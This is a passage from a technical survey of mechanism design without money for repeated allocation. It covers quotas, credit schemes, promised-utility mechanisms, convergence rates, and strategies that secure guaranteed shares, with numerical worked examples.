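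The basic design is an all-pay auction, in which agents pay for their reports whether they win or lose. In the running example, the planner can start from the second-price auction. An agent who bids 1 wins only by a coin flip against another bid of 1, and pays 0.25 on average. An agent who bids 5 pays 1 whenever the rival bids 1, and pays 5 half the time when the rival also bids 5, for an average of 1.75. The planner charges these averages as fixed prices, 0.25 credits for a "low" report and 1.75 for a "high" report, and the higher report wins the item as before.

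The difference of 1.5 credits serves the same purpose as lost future utility under a quota. An agent reports truthfully when this difference is between 0.5 and 2.5, so if the credits were real money, truthful reporting would be optimal in every round. Because the agent is charged for every report, its spending depends only on its own reports. Rivals cannot drain its account by bidding up the price, and the planner can forecast how many credits an honest agent will need.

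That forecast determines the endowment. As Lin and colleagues explain, each agent receives slightly more than its expected spending, and the margin becomes negligible relative to T as T grows. In the running example, an honest agent spends an average of 100 credits over 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 7.5. If the planner gives it 115, it can afford 60 "high" reports and 40 "low" ones, and it will fall short only about 2 per cent of the time.

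The margin protects honest agents from bad luck, but it also gives agents a reason to misreport. An agent that expects to have 50 high values has enough credits for 60 "high" reports, and leftover credits are worthless after the last round. It can use the extra ten to report "high" in rounds where its value is 1, and each false report adds 0.5 to its expected utility. The total gain is about 5, compared with the 200 it would get from truthful play. If both agents do this, they make about 20 false reports and the welfare gap is about 0.2 per round, more than twice the gap under strict quotas.

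The gain from misreporting and the welfare gap both shrink as the horizon grows. With T = 10,000 and a margin of two standard deviations, they are about 0.005 and 0.02 per round, a tenth of the figures for 100 rounds. The margin must grow slightly faster than √T for the chance that an honest agent runs out to vanish too, so the gain falls slightly more slowly than 1/√T. The general theorem by Gorokh and colleagues similarly shows that, for any payment mechanism the planner converts, the gain from misreporting and the loss of performance both tend to zero as T grows.

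This is weaker than incentive compatibility. Balseiro and colleagues point out that truthful reporting is not an exact equilibrium of the 2016 mechanism at any finite horizon, and the leftover credits in the example show why. An agent might not bother to work out a plan that gains it 2.5 per cent, but the theorem does not cover what happens if every agent does. For two agents, Gorokh and colleagues prove that the loss vanishes even in the worst equilibrium of one particular credit mechanism. The 2017 conference version uses this to show that an exactly incentive compatible mechanism with vanishing loss exists. Jackson and Sonnenschein's result on all equilibria holds for any number of agents, but it requires joint checks that make their mechanism harder to run.

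*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) reuses the conversion with different endowments, for goods that several agents can enjoy at once. Each agent starts with credits equal to its share times T, whatever its value distribution. The planner runs a payment mechanism every round and deducts the payments from the agents' balances. An agent must stop participating once its balance falls below the largest payment the mechanism could require. Payments must total at least one credit whenever the planner supplies the good, so the total endowment also limits how often the good can be supplied.

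### A lottery as a means of payment

Cavallo (2014), in *Incentive Compatible Two-Tiered Resource Allocation Without Money*, adapts payment rules to a one-round problem. The planner has one scarce item, such as time on a fast computing cluster, and an unlimited supply of an ordinary substitute, such as time on a standard cluster. Each agent can use only one of the two. The substitute is worth 1 to every agent, and agents differ in how much more they value the scarce item.

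In the simplest scheme, every agent except the highest bidder gets the substitute. The highest bidder instead gets a lottery ticket that wins the scarce item with probability 1/b, where b is the second-highest bid, and otherwise wins nothing. An agent with value v expects v/b from the ticket, which exceeds the substitute's value of 1 only if v is greater than b. Truthful bidding is therefore optimal for the same reason as in a second-price auction, except that the winner risks getting nothing instead of paying a price.

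The risk wastes value, however. In Cavallo's example, four agents value the item at 2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2, and the expected total value is 4.11. Giving the scarce item to one of the four at random and the substitute to the rest would yield 4.63. Cavallo proves that no truthful mechanism beats random allocation when agents' values come from the same distribution with an increasing hazard rate, such as a uniform or normal distribution. Lotteries can help when a few values are very large. In one heavy-tailed example with two agents, they raise the expected total from 3 to about 3.17.

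If someone outside the group can use the substitutes that the agents give up, another of Cavallo's schemes approaches full efficiency as the number of agents grows. Repeated allocation doesn't need an outsider, because when an agent gives up its claim on a later item to get today's, the later item goes to someone else and its value is not lost.

### What happens when the planner has the distribution wrong

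The theorems on quotas and on converted payment mechanisms both assume that the planner knows how each agent's values are distributed, which Lin and colleagues regard as the theorems' critical limitation. To set a quota in the running example, the planner has to know accurately how often each agent has a high value, but doesn't have to know that the values are 5 and 1.

Suppose the planner sets both quotas at 50 per cent, but the second agent's value is actually 5 in 70 per cent of rounds. Leaving chance variation aside, this agent must report "low" in 20 of every 100 rounds even though its value is high. Its average utility falls from the first-best level of 2.7 to 2.2. The first agent, whose quota is correct, gets 2.0 instead of its first-best 1.7. The total falls from 4.4 to 4.2 per round.

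A quota that is too generous harms the other agents instead. If the second agent's value is 5 in only 30 per cent of rounds, its quota allows 20 more "high" reports per 100 rounds than it needs. Its utility rises from 1.3 to 1.4, while the first agent's falls from 2.3 to 2.0. Credits have the same problem, because the planner uses the distributions to calculate both the endowments and the prices.

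Adding rounds does not reduce these losses. At T = 100, an error of 4 percentage points in the assumed frequency causes about as many false reports as chance does. At T = 10,000, an error of 0.4 points has the same effect. Long horizons make quotas nearly efficient in theory, but they also require more precise knowledge of the agents' value distributions.

*To Spend or to Gain* (2024) criticizes the mechanisms produced by Gorokh and colleagues' conversion as complex and dependent on exact central knowledge of every agent's distribution. "Exact" is too strong for the conference version of Gorokh and colleagues' paper, which shows that the planner can work from random samples of each agent's values, with about twice the computation of the original payment mechanism. But the samples have to be honest, and an agent has a reason to distort them if they come from its own reports. An agent that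 has high values half the time, but persuades the planner that the figure is 70 per cent, gets 20 extra "high" reports in every 100 rounds and gains about 0.1 per round for as long as the scheme lasts.

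## Theorems on mechanisms that promise future allocations

The planner can track each agent's promised utility, which is the future utility it has committed to give that agent, and update it after every round of reports. Promised utility falls for an agent that has just claimed the item and rises for one that has yielded it. Quotas and credits instead give each agent a budget at the start and let the agent decide when to use it. Mechanisms based on promised utility can make truthful reporting an exact equilibrium, and in many cases they lose much less value than quotas do.

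### Payments in future utility

Guo, Conitzer and Reeves designed an early mechanism of this kind in 2009. Guo (2010) gives the fullest account in *Computationally Feasible Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design*. The planner starts from a one-round auction with payments, but replaces the payments with changes to who gets later items.

In the running example, both agents begin in a default state with equal prospects. The higher report wins, and a coin flip settles ties. An agent that reports "high" gives up 0.5 units of future utility, which is just enough to stop it from exaggerating when its value is 1. The planner takes this utility through a lottery. If only one agent reports "high", its rival has a small chance of getting every later item, about 1 in 186 when γ = 0.98.

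Under such a permanent award, one agent loses 1.90 per round, its whole utility in the default state, while its rival gains only 1.10, going from 1.90 to 3. The rival therefore receives about 58 per cent of what the first agent loses, and Guo calls the missing 42 per cent a gift tax. When both agents report "high", they get most of what they give up back from each other. The planner collects the tax by leaving the item unallocated forever with a probability of about 1 in 445.

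The two agents together give up 0.5 per round on average, so the tax destroys about 0.21 per round, which is the entire welfare gap. The total value is 3.79 per round instead of 4, or 94.8 per cent of the first-best. More patience does not help, because as γ rises, a permanent award becomes less likely but matters more to the agents when it happens.

Guo proves three guarantees for agents who share the same value distribution:

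| Agents and values | Share of first-best value | Patience that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, high or low values | at least 0.94 | γ ≥ 1/2 |
| Two agents, any distribution | at least 0.85 | γ ≥ 2/3 |
| n agents, any distribution | at least 0.75 | γ ≥ n²/(n² + 3/4) |

A lottery guarantees only half of the first-best with two agents and 1/n with n agents. The mechanism needs patient agents because they give up future utility instead of money, and they must have enough of it to cover the most they could have to give up. For ten agents, the formula in the last row requires γ to be at least 0.993. These thresholds are sufficient for every distribution, but some distributions may require less patience.

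With general values, an agent gives up future allocations worth the expected value that its report takes away from its rival. With more than two agents, an agent that gives up future allocations risks permanent exclusion, after which the others continue with the mechanism for one fewer agent.

The loss persists because the planner can promise only to continue as before, give everything to one agent forever, or stop allocating altogether. A planner with a finer range of promises can punish an agent while losing less total value.

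### The promised-utility recursion

Economists developed the general framework around 1990 to study long-term contracts and repeated games. It replaces the whole history of reports and awards with one number per agent, which represents what the agent can now expect from the planner. That number is enough because values are independent across rounds, so the history doesn't help predict an agent's future values.

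A mechanism in this framework consists of three things:

- The state U = (U₁, …, Uₙ) lists the average utility per round that the planner owes each agent from this round onwards.
- The allocation rule pᵢ(v | U) is agent i's chance of getting the item when the reports are v = (v₁, …, vₙ). These chances cannot be negative or add up to more than 1.
- The next promise wᵢ(v | U) is what the planner will owe agent i from the next round onwards, after the reports v. Together, these promises form the next state.

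The planner must choose the last two so that they satisfy three constraints. The first is promise-keeping. An agent's expected utility from this round and its next promise must add up to what the planner owes it now:

Uᵢ = E[(1 − γ) vᵢ pᵢ(v | U) + γ wᵢ(v | U)].

The second constraint is truth-telling. Let Pᵢ(r) and Wᵢ(r) be agent i's chance of winning and its next promise if it reports r, averaged over the other agents' truthful reports. For every true value x and every possible report r,

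(1 − γ) x Pᵢ(x) + γ Wᵢ(x) ≥ (1 − γ) x Pᵢ(r) + γ Wᵢ(r).

The third constraint is that the planner must be able to deliver whatever it promises. If R is the set of states that the mechanism uses, then

w(v | U) must lie in R for every U in R and every v.

A set R with this property is called self-generating. The planner can deliver every state in R because each round leads to another state in R, from which the planner can repeat the procedure. In Guo's mechanism, for example, R contains every mixture of the default state, the two permanent awards and the state in which nobody gets anything.

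The planner can keep its promises only by awarding items, so R must lie within the set of utilities the planner could deliver if it saw every value. The outer edge of this set is the efficient frontier, where one agent can gain only if another loses. The first-best is the point on the frontier with the highest total utility.

Truth-telling almost determines how promises respond to reports. For continuous values,

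Wᵢ(x) = Wᵢ(0) − ((1 − γ)/γ) × [x Pᵢ(x) − ∫ Pᵢ(y) dy], with y running from 0 to x.

The expression in square brackets is what an agent with value x would expect to pay in a truthful auction with the same allocation rule. If two agents have values that are uniform between 0 and 1, and the higher value wins, then Pᵢ(x) = x and the expected payment is x²/2. An agent with value 0.9 gives up 0.405 units of utility, and one with value 0.2 gives up 0.02.

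### One round of a mechanism with moving weights

The formula fixes each agent's next promise on average, but leaves open how it varies with the other agents' reports. Balseiro and colleagues use this freedom to keep the promises as far inside the frontier as possible. Their planner gives each agent a weight αᵢ and awards the item to the agent with the largest weighted value αᵢvᵢ. For two agents, the first agent's next promise is

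w₁ = W₁(v₁) − (α₂/α₁) × (W₂(v₂) − E[W₂]),

and the second agent's formula mirrors it. What one agent gives up by reporting a high value therefore goes to the other. The weighted sum of the two promises is the same whatever the agents report, so no combination of reports can oblige the planner to raise both promises at once.

Take the two agents with uniform values again, with γ = 0.98. Under the first-best, each would get 1/3 per round. Suppose the planner has promised each of them 0.32, which is 96 per cent of that. One round then works as follows:

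1. The promises are equal, so the weights are equal too.
2. The agents report 0.9 and 0.6, and the first agent gets the item.
3. The prices are 0.405 and 0.18, against an average price of 1/6. After multiplication by (1 − γ)/γ, the excess over the average is 0.0049 for the first agent and 0.0003 for the second.
4. The average next promise is 0.3197. The planner subtracts each agent's excess from its own promise and adds it to the other's. The first agent's promise falls to 0.3151, and the second's rises to 0.3243.
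5. The planner resets the weights for the next round. It adds the same amount to both promises until they reach the frontier, scaled down to 96 per cent of its size, and reads the weights from the slope at that point. The first agent's value now counts for about 1.4 per cent less than the second's.

If the first agent's value is 0.9 again in the next round, it will lose to any rival whose value is above 0.887. This distortion is small after one round but accumulates when an agent has a run of high values.

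Eventually one agent's promise becomes so low that another high report might push it below zero. From then on, the two-agent mechanism stops using reports and allocates the item by a lottery with fixed odds. In simulations by Balseiro and colleagues, this switch happened after 409 rounds on average in one case and 1,396 in another with more patient agents. The resulting loss of efficiency barely affects the theorem, because discounting gives distant rounds so little weight. With γ = 0.98, a round 400 rounds ahead counts for about 0.03 per cent as much as the present one. But an organisation that cares about its users in year ten as much as in year one would find this loss hard to accept.

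Guo and Hörner (2020), in *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, find a similar decline in a related problem, where a planner allocates to a single agent whose value switches between two levels. They solve for the best mechanism and find that its efficiency falls over time, which would not happen with payments.

### How quickly the welfare gap shrinks

For two agents with continuous values, Balseiro and colleagues prove that their mechanism's welfare gap is at most of order 1 − γ, and that no mechanism can improve on this order when the agents' values come from the same distribution. Their proof of this limit lets the planner see one agent's values. Having to motivate the other agent still causes a loss of order 1 − γ.

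The gap under quotas shrinks no faster than √(1 − γ). At γ = 0.98, this rate is 14 per cent and the faster rate, 1 − γ, is 2 per cent, before each is multiplied by an unknown constant. Balseiro and colleagues prove the quota result for agents with two possible values and the faster rate for agents with continuous values, so part of the difference could come from the values instead of the mechanisms.

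Blanchard and Jaillet settle this by finding rates for promise-based mechanisms under general distributions. For any number n of agents with similar continuous distributions, they prove a rate of 1 − γ. Balseiro and colleagues had proved only (1 − γ)^(1/(n + 4)), which is 57 per cent at γ = 0.98 with three agents.

Their mechanism keeps the promises inside a ball of radius r that lies a distance δ from the efficient frontier. In each round, the planner allocates as if aiming for the frontier, so it delivers slightly more than it owes and its next promises can move inwards by about (1 − γ)δ. To keep agents truthful, the promises must also move sideways by about 1 − γ. A sideways step of length s from the surface of the ball ends about s²/(2r) outside it. The inward movement compensates for this if (1 − γ)δ is at least of order (1 − γ)²/r, so δ must be at least of order (1 − γ)/r.

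The distance δ is the mechanism's loss in value, up to a constant, so the planner wants the largest possible ball close to the first-best point. If the frontier curves smoothly there, a ball of fixed size fits against it, and the loss is of order 1 − γ. If the frontier has a sharp corner, only a small ball can get close. The best compromise makes r and δ equal, with both of order √(1 − γ). If the frontier is flat, the planner can in effect use much larger balls, and the loss can become exponentially small.

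| Agents' values | Welfare gap with discounting | Welfare gap over T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Any bounded distributions | at most order √(1 − γ) | at most order 1/√T |
| Densities bounded above and below on a shared interval | order 1 − γ | between orders 1/T and (log T)/T |
| Discrete, typical case without relevant ties | order √(1 − γ) | order 1/√T |
| Discrete, with relevant ties | at most order (1 − γ)e^(−c/√(1 − γ)) | between orders 1/T and (log T)/T |

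In the last row, c is a positive constant that depends on the distributions. The table leaves out the special cases in which a single round already achieves the first-best. In all other cases, the wasted last round keeps the finite-horizon gap at least of order 1/T. Blanchard and Jaillet conjecture that the logarithm in the second row is necessary, even for two agents with uniform values, but this remains open.

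Rates between these cases also occur. In one of Blanchard and Jaillet's examples, the first agent's value is 1/2 or 3/2, and the second's is continuous but rarely close to 1/2. The planner then has few chances to shift the item between them without losing much value, and the gap is of order (1 − γ)^(3/4).

With many agents, it is enough for each to have some others with similar values. Blanchard and Jaillet draw an arrow from agent i to agent j if agent i's value is often just below agent j's when agent j's is the highest. The planner can then punish agent j with little loss of value by giving the item to agent i. The rate 1 − γ is achievable if the agents whose reports matter can be divided into groups of two or more in which arrows lead from every agent to every other.

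### A flat frontier

In the running example, the agents tie in half of all rounds, and the planner can choose who wins the ties. If the first agent wins every tie, it gets 2.75 per round and the second gets 1.25. If the second wins every tie, the figures are reversed. The frontier is therefore a straight line between (2.75, 1.25) and (1.25, 2.75), and the total is 4 everywhere on it.

Blanchard and Jaillet's condition for an exponentially small gap is that every agent whose reports the planner needs has a positive chance of tying with another agent for the highest value. Both agents in the running example tie for the highest value half the time, so the condition holds.

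The exponential rate is only an upper bound, and in this example a simple rule eliminates the gap. The agent with priority wins ties, and priority passes to the other agent whenever the holder reports "high" and the other reports "low".

To see why agents report truthfully, consider what priority is worth. The holder gets 1.5 more than its rival in an average round. Priority changes hands with probability 1/4, so the holder keeps it three times as often as it loses it. The total advantage D of holding priority now therefore satisfies

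D = 1.5 + γ(3/4 − 1/4)D, so D = 1.5/(1 − γ/2).

If either agent reports "high" instead of "low", its chance of winning the current item rises by 1/2. Its chance of holding priority in the next round falls by 1/2, which reduces its expected discounted future payoff by γD/2. With γ = 0.98, this loss is 1.44. Truthful reporting is optimal when the loss is between 0.5 and 2.5, as it is for every γ of at least 1/2, and the welfare gap is then exactly zero.

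The rule also works over T equally weighted rounds if the planner gives the last item to whoever holds priority. Priority is then always worth 3, and a "high" report always lowers an agent's expected future value by 1.5. Every round except the last yields the full 4, so the gap is 1/T, the smallest any mechanism can achieve. Over 100 rounds the gap is 0.01, compared with 0.08 for quotas.

Guo notes that Athey and Bagwell had already found exact efficiency with imperfectly patient agents in a model of colluding firms with finitely many types, where it also depended on breaking ties unevenly. Guo's computer search for the best mechanism covered six cases with high and low values, and in three of them the result matched the first-best to four decimal places.

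### A corner

Now suppose the first agent's value is still 5 or 1, but the second agent's is 4 or 2, again with equal probability. The first-best gives the item to the first agent when its value is 5 and to the second agent otherwise. The agents get 2.5 and 1.5 per round, and the total is again 4.

There are no ties, so the planner can no longer shift the item without lowering the total value. To favour the first agent, the planner has to give it the item in a round worth 1 to it and at least 2 to the second agent. To favour the second agent, the planner has to take the item from the first in a round worth 5 to the first and at most 4 to the second. Either change lowers the total value in that round by at least 1. The point (2.5, 1.5) is therefore a corner of the frontier, with straight edges running to (2.75, 1) and (1.25, 2.5). The total is 3.75 at both of those points, compared with 4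 at the corner.

Under Blanchard and Jaillet's conditions, this is a slow case. The planner doesn't need the second agent's reports, because the first agent's value is never between 2 and 4. But it needs to know whether the first agent's value is 5 or 1, since the second agent's values lie between them. The first agent also never ties with anyone. For a discrete distribution with such an agent, the best possible mechanism has a gap of order √(1 − γ), or 1/√T over a finite horizon.

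Quotas therefore do not cause the slow convergence here. Balseiro and colleagues observe that quotas can achieve order √(1 − γ) if agents are approximately truthful, and no mechanism improves on that order in this example. In the running example, by contrast, the priority rule removes a loss that remains under quotas.

These rates describe what happens as γ approaches 1, and small changes in values can alter them abruptly. If the second agent's values were 4.99 and 1.01, the frontier would have a corner and the best rate would be √(1 − γ). But the planner could still use the priority rule. It would sometimes give the item to the wrong agent, losing 0.01 each time, and the gap would be only 0.0025 per round. When agents are moderately patient, the value lost in a shift matters more to the planner than whether the values are exactly equal.

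### Why some credit schemes appear to converge faster

Gorokh and colleagues' conversion of payment mechanisms into credit schemes has a welfare gap of order 1/T for discrete values, while Blanchard and Jaillet prove that 1/√T is the best possible rate in typical discrete cases. These results are compatible because they use different standards of truthfulness. Gorokh and colleagues allow an agent to gain up to about √((log T)/T) per round by lying, whereas Blanchard and Jaillet allow no gain.

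A margin against bad luck also gives agents spare claims to misuse, as with the credit endowments in the previous section. In the example with a corner, suppose the planner lets the first agent claim the item up to a fixed number of times in 100 rounds and gives it to the second agent in the remaining rounds. With a limit of 50 claims, the welfare gap is about 0.08 per round. Raising the limit to 60 would reduce the gap to less than 0.001 if the first agent claimed only when its value is 5, but would increase it to about 0.2 if that agent also used its spare claims.

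A generous limit is therefore better than a strict one if agents tell the truth even when they could gain by lying, and worse if they don't. Blanchard and Jaillet likewise describe the two rates as a tradeoff, in which a planner can reduce the welfare gap by tolerating a larger incentive to lie. We cannot tell from the theorems whether real users would tell the truth despite that incentive.

### What the planner must know and promise

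All these results assume that the planner knows every agent's value distribution, but Blanchard and Jaillet observe that the general √(1 − γ) rate requires only an estimate of what each agent would get under the first-best. The faster rates also require knowing the shape of the frontier near that point.

Even the priority rule works only for some distributions. Suppose both agents are very patient and the second agent's value is 5 in 70 per cent of rounds instead of half. Priority is then worth about 3.8. When the first agent does not hold priority and its value is 5, reporting "high" raises its chance of winning by only 0.3, which is worth 1.5. Reporting "low" gives it a 70 per cent chance of gaining priority, which is worth about 2.7. The first agent therefore reports "low" even though its value is high.

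The planner must also keep promises that it will later regret. In Guo's mechanism, it may have to exclude an agent permanently or leave the item unused in every later round. In the mechanism of Balseiro and colleagues, it eventually has to ignore reports and allocate the item at random. Everyone could gain from starting over at that point, so the planner's commitment is hardest to keep then, which is also when it matters most.

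Truthful reporting is only one equilibrium of these mechanisms, and the theorems do not show that all the others are nearly as good. By contrast, all equilibria of Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas become efficient in the limit.

Finally, users may not understand the rules. Under the moving-weights mechanism, an agent only has to report its value, but it must trust that honesty is in its interest, because checking this would involve integrals over other agents' distributions. Guo raises the same concern about mechanisms found by computer search, and warns that agents who don't understand how a mechanism works may behave irrationally. Some promises are easier to explain. Guo and Hörner express their single agent's promised utility as the number of units it may claim in a row, and the priority rule can be stated in two sentences. Both depend on special features of their settings, and neither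 provides a general method for many agents with different distributions.

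## Theorems on what one agent can secure against all others

Most of the results so far assume that the agents play an equilibrium, but some agents will misunderstand the rules, and others may bid together against an outsider. Other theorems therefore concern how much a single agent can secure when it knows only its own value distribution and everyone else may be working against it. Its rivals may share information and coordinate every move, but they must act in each round without seeing the agent's value for that round.

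Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas already protect an honest agent in this way, but to set them the planner has to know the distributions of the agents' values. In the mechanisms below, the planner initially knows only the fair shares.

### Why a guarantee holds in every equilibrium

Suppose an agent has a strategy that secures a utility of at least g whatever the others do. As with quotas, every equilibrium then gives the agent at least g, because otherwise it would gain by switching to that strategy. This holds even for equilibria that nobody has described, and whether or not the agent uses the safe strategy in them. In an approximate equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than δ by changing its strategy, the agent still gets at least g − δ.

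The more each agent can secure, the higher the guaranteed total utility in equilibrium. In the running example, if both agents can secure half of their ideal utility, the guaranteed total is 2.5 per round, which is less than a lottery yields. If they can secure 62.5 per cent, it is 3.125. If they can secure their fair floors, every equilibrium yields the first-best total of 4.

All the guarantees in this section hold up to an error per round that vanishes as the number of rounds grows.

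### A fixed bid secures half of ideal utility

The simplest mechanism is a first-price auction with credits. The planner issues T credits for T rounds, and an agent with share α receives αT of them. In each round, the highest bidder wins the item and spends the credits it bid. The planner destroys those credits, and the losers spend nothing.

Gorokh and colleagues proved in 2019 that, leaving chance variation aside, any agent can secure half of its ideal utility in this auction. The agent bids 2 credits whenever its value for the item is in the top α fraction of its possible values, and nothing otherwise.

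Suppose first that the agent still has credits at the end. Its rivals must have spent at least 2 credits in every round in which they outbid it. Together they started with fewer than T credits, so they outbid it in fewer than half of the rounds. They couldn't tell which rounds the agent wanted, so they also outbid it in fewer than half of those.

If the agent runs out of credits, it has spent all αT of them at 2 per win, so it has won αT/2 rounds, half of the rounds it wanted.

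In both cases, the rounds it won are a fair sample of the ones it wanted, so winning half of those gives it half of its ideal utility. A fixed bid of x would give it fractions of 1 − 1/x and 1/x in the two cases, and the smaller fraction is largest when x is 2. An agent that bid 1 could lose almost every round, while one that bid 4 would be hard to block but would run out of budget after winning a quarter of the rounds it wanted.

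The agent gets only half of its ideal utility even if nobody else ever bids, because it still spends 2 credits on each win and runs out halfway through. An agent with a large share α can do better by bidding 2 − α, which secures a fraction 1/(2 − α) of its ideal utility, or two-thirds when α = 1/2.

The original theorem covers several items per round and agents whose values for different items interact. Banerjee and colleagues add a minimum price to extend the guarantee of one half to requests that last several rounds. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (2026) presents a mechanism with robust guarantees for agents whose requests wait in queues.

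### Random bids secure 59 per cent

For several years, the best known guarantee that held for every distribution was one half, which researchers had reached with quite different mechanisms. Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025) improved on it without changing the auction. Their agent still bids only when its value is in its top α fraction, but it draws each bid uniformly at random between 0 and c = 1 + √2 (about 2.41).

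To see where this number comes from, let y be the highest rival bid in a round. If the agent wants the item, it wins with probability 1 − y/c, and its expected payment is (c² − y²)/(2c). The rivals pay y whenever the agent does not want the item, which happens in a fraction 1 − α of rounds. They have (1 − α)T credits, so y can average at most 1 over the game.

If the agent finishes with credits left, it has therefore won at least a fraction 1 − 1/c of the rounds it wanted.

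If it runs out, let a be the average rival bid up to that point, and let P be the agent's average payment per wanted round. Its credits last for a fraction 1/P of the game, so it wins a fraction (1 − a/c)/P of the rounds it wanted. For a given average a, the agent pays most when the rivals always bid exactly a, so P is at most (c² − a²)/(2c). The fraction won is then at least

(1 − a/c) × 2c/(c² − a²) = 2/(c + a).

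The rivals want *a* to be large, but their credits must last as long as the agent's, so *a* cannot exceed *P*. This limits *a* to (√2 − 1)*c*, and the fraction won is at least √2/*c*. Setting 1 − 1/*c* equal to √2/*c* gives *c* = 1 + √2, and both fractions are then 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

The rivals do the most damage by bidding 1 in every round. The agent then wins 58.6 per cent of the rounds it wants and pays an average of exactly 1 credit per wanted round. Both sides run out of credits at the end.

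Randomising helps because the agent no longer bids every time the full amount needed to deter others. Its bids average 1.21 instead of 2, so if nobody opposes it, its credits last for 83 per cent of the game instead of half.

Suppose four agents with equal shares play 100 rounds, and each starts with 25 credits. An agent wants the first item and draws a bid of 1.70, while its rivals bid 1.20, 0.40 and 0. It wins and has 23.30 credits left. The next time it wants an item, it draws a bid of 0.60, loses to a bid of 1.20 and keeps its 23.30 credits. With fixed bids of 2, it would have won both items but had only 21 credits left.

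Lin and colleagues also prove that no static strategy can guarantee more than 0.6 of ideal utility in this auction across all shares and distributions. A static strategy chooses its bid from the current value alone, except that it stops bidding when its credits run out. Uniform bids are therefore within about 0.014 of the best possible static guarantee. Getting above 0.6, toward the general ceiling of 1 − 1/e (about 0.632), requires a different auction or a strategy that is not static.

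### The Competitive Subsidy Mechanism

In a later paper, Lin and colleagues change the auction by removing the bids. Their Competitive Subsidy Mechanism has four rules:

1. An agent with share α starts with αT credits.
2. In each round, every agent with a positive balance either requests the item or does not.
3. The planner picks the winner at random from the agents who requested it, with equal chances.
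4. If k agents requested the item, the winner pays b × k/(k + 1) credits, where b is a constant, and nobody else pays.

The planner sets b to 8/3. The winner then pays more when more agents want the item:

| Agents requesting | Chance of winning | Winner pays | Expected payment per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Very many | near 0 | up to 2.67 | near 0 |

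The same four agents start with 25 credits each. If three of them request the first item, the planner gives it to one of the three at random, and that agent's balance falls to 23. If the same agent is the only one to request the second item, it gets the item for 1.33 credits and has 21.67 left.

The safe strategy is to request the item whenever the agent's current value is in its top α fraction. This secures 5/8 of ideal utility, and the proof again has two cases. Let k now be the number of rivals who request the item in a given round, so there are k + 1 requests if the agent also requests it.

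If the agent has credits left, k rivals who request the item reduce its chance of winning by k/(k + 1). When the agent does not request the item, one of those rivals wins and pays b × k/(k + 1) credits, which is b times that reduction. The agent makes no request in a fraction 1 − α of rounds, and the rivals have (1 − α)T credits, so they can reduce its chance of winning by at most 1/b on average. The agent therefore wins at least a fraction 1 − 1/b of the rounds it wants.

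**Suppose the agent runs out of credits.** Up to that point, let u be the average of 1/(k + 1), the agent's chance of winning a round it wants, and let w be the average of 1/(k + 2). The agent spends bw per wanted round on average, so its credits last for a fraction 1/(bw) of the game, and it wins a fraction u/(bw) of all the rounds it wants.

The rivals face two limits. Their credits must last as long as the agent's, which requires 1 − u ≤ w. The second limit is arithmetical. For every whole number k, 1/(k + 2) is at most 1/6 + (1/3) × 1/(k + 1), so w ≤ 1/6 + u/3. Rearranged, the two limits are

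u ≥ 1 − w and u ≥ 3w − 1/2.

Adding one-third of the first to two-thirds of the second gives u ≥ 5w/3. The agent therefore wins at least a fraction 5/(3b) of the rounds it wants.

Raising b makes rivals use more credits to block the agent, but it also makes the agent's own credits run out sooner. With b = 8/3, both 1 − 1/b and 5/(3b) equal 5/8. The rivals can hold the agent to 5/8 by having exactly one of them request the item in three-quarters of the rounds. The agent then wins 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/2) = 5/8 of the rounds it wants, and everyone's credits run out at the same time.

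The discount for a lone winner is essential. If the winner always paid the same price p, a large group of rivals could all request the same item, which would leave the agent almost no chance of winning and require only one payment of p from the group. They could do this in a fraction 1/p of rounds, while an unopposed agent could afford only a fraction 1/p of the rounds it wanted. The guarantee would again be one half, at p = 2. Under the subsidy rule, an unopposed agent pays half of what the winner pays when many agents request the item.

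The mechanism in effect draws a bid uniformly between 0 and 1 for each agent who requests the item, then charges the average winning bid, which is k/(k + 1) when k agents make requests. This improves on the auction because rivals can no longer choose a damaging bid, such as 1 in every round. They can only decide how many of them make a request.

Lin and colleagues looked for a better price rule by searching a grid of prices for one, two and three requests. They found none that secured more than 0.625 for agents with small equal shares who request their favourite rounds. The search is strong evidence but not a proof, and it does not cover strategies that react to the history of play.

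The error in the theorem is of order √((log T)/T). Ignoring an unknown constant factor, this is about 0.2 for 100 rounds and 0.03 for 10,000, so the small improvement from 0.586 to 0.625 matters only over long horizons. For two agents with equal shares, the proof gives 0.675 instead of 0.625. Lowering b to 2.4 raises this to 0.75, the most any rule can guarantee both agents.

### Securing the fair floor by reporting

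The strategies so far treat all of an agent's favourite rounds alike. An agent with values between 0 and 1 and a share of 1/2 makes the same request, or draws from the same range of bids, whether its value is 0.55 or 0.95, so it can lose a round it values at 0.95 as easily as one it values at 0.55. Csóka instead aims for the fair floor, which is what the agent would get by sharing efficiently with copies of itself.

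In the mechanism that Csóka first posted in 2025, each agent reports its value distribution before the first round and its value in every round. The planner multiplies each reported value by a weight chosen for that agent and gives the item to the agent with the highest result. For each pair of agents, the planner also keeps accounts of how much each agent's reports have helped or hurt the other. The planner excludes an agent from all later rounds if its account with any other agent falls below a fixed limit.

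Csóka gives an example with three agents who have equal shares. The first agent's values are uniform between 2 and 14, the second's are uniform between 5 and 11, and the third's value is always 8. The weights are 0.84, 0.96 and 1. If the agents report 12, 9 and 8, the weighted values are 10.08, 8.64 and 8, so the first agent wins.

The planner then updates the accounts. If everyone is honest, the third agent expects 2.79 per round. The third agent cannot win when the first reports more than about 9.52, because the first agent's weighted value is then above 8. The report of 12 therefore lowers the third agent's expectation to zero, so the planner deducts 2.79 from the first agent's account with the third. A report below 9.52 would have raised the third agent's expectation to 4.44, and the planner would have added the difference of 1.66. An honest first agent reports more than 9.52 in 37 per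 cent of rounds, so its additions and deductions cancel out on average.

This protects an honest agent in two ways. Its accounts drift only by chance, typically by about √T, while the limits are of order √T × ln T, so it is unlikely to lose access. Rivals can hurt it only by making reports that lower its expected utility, and each of these reports also lowers their accounts with it. The total damage they can do is therefore also of order √T × ln T, which becomes negligible per round as T grows. Rivals can also lie about their distributions, but this only changes the weights, which the planner chooses so that every agent gets at least its floor whatever distributions the agents report.

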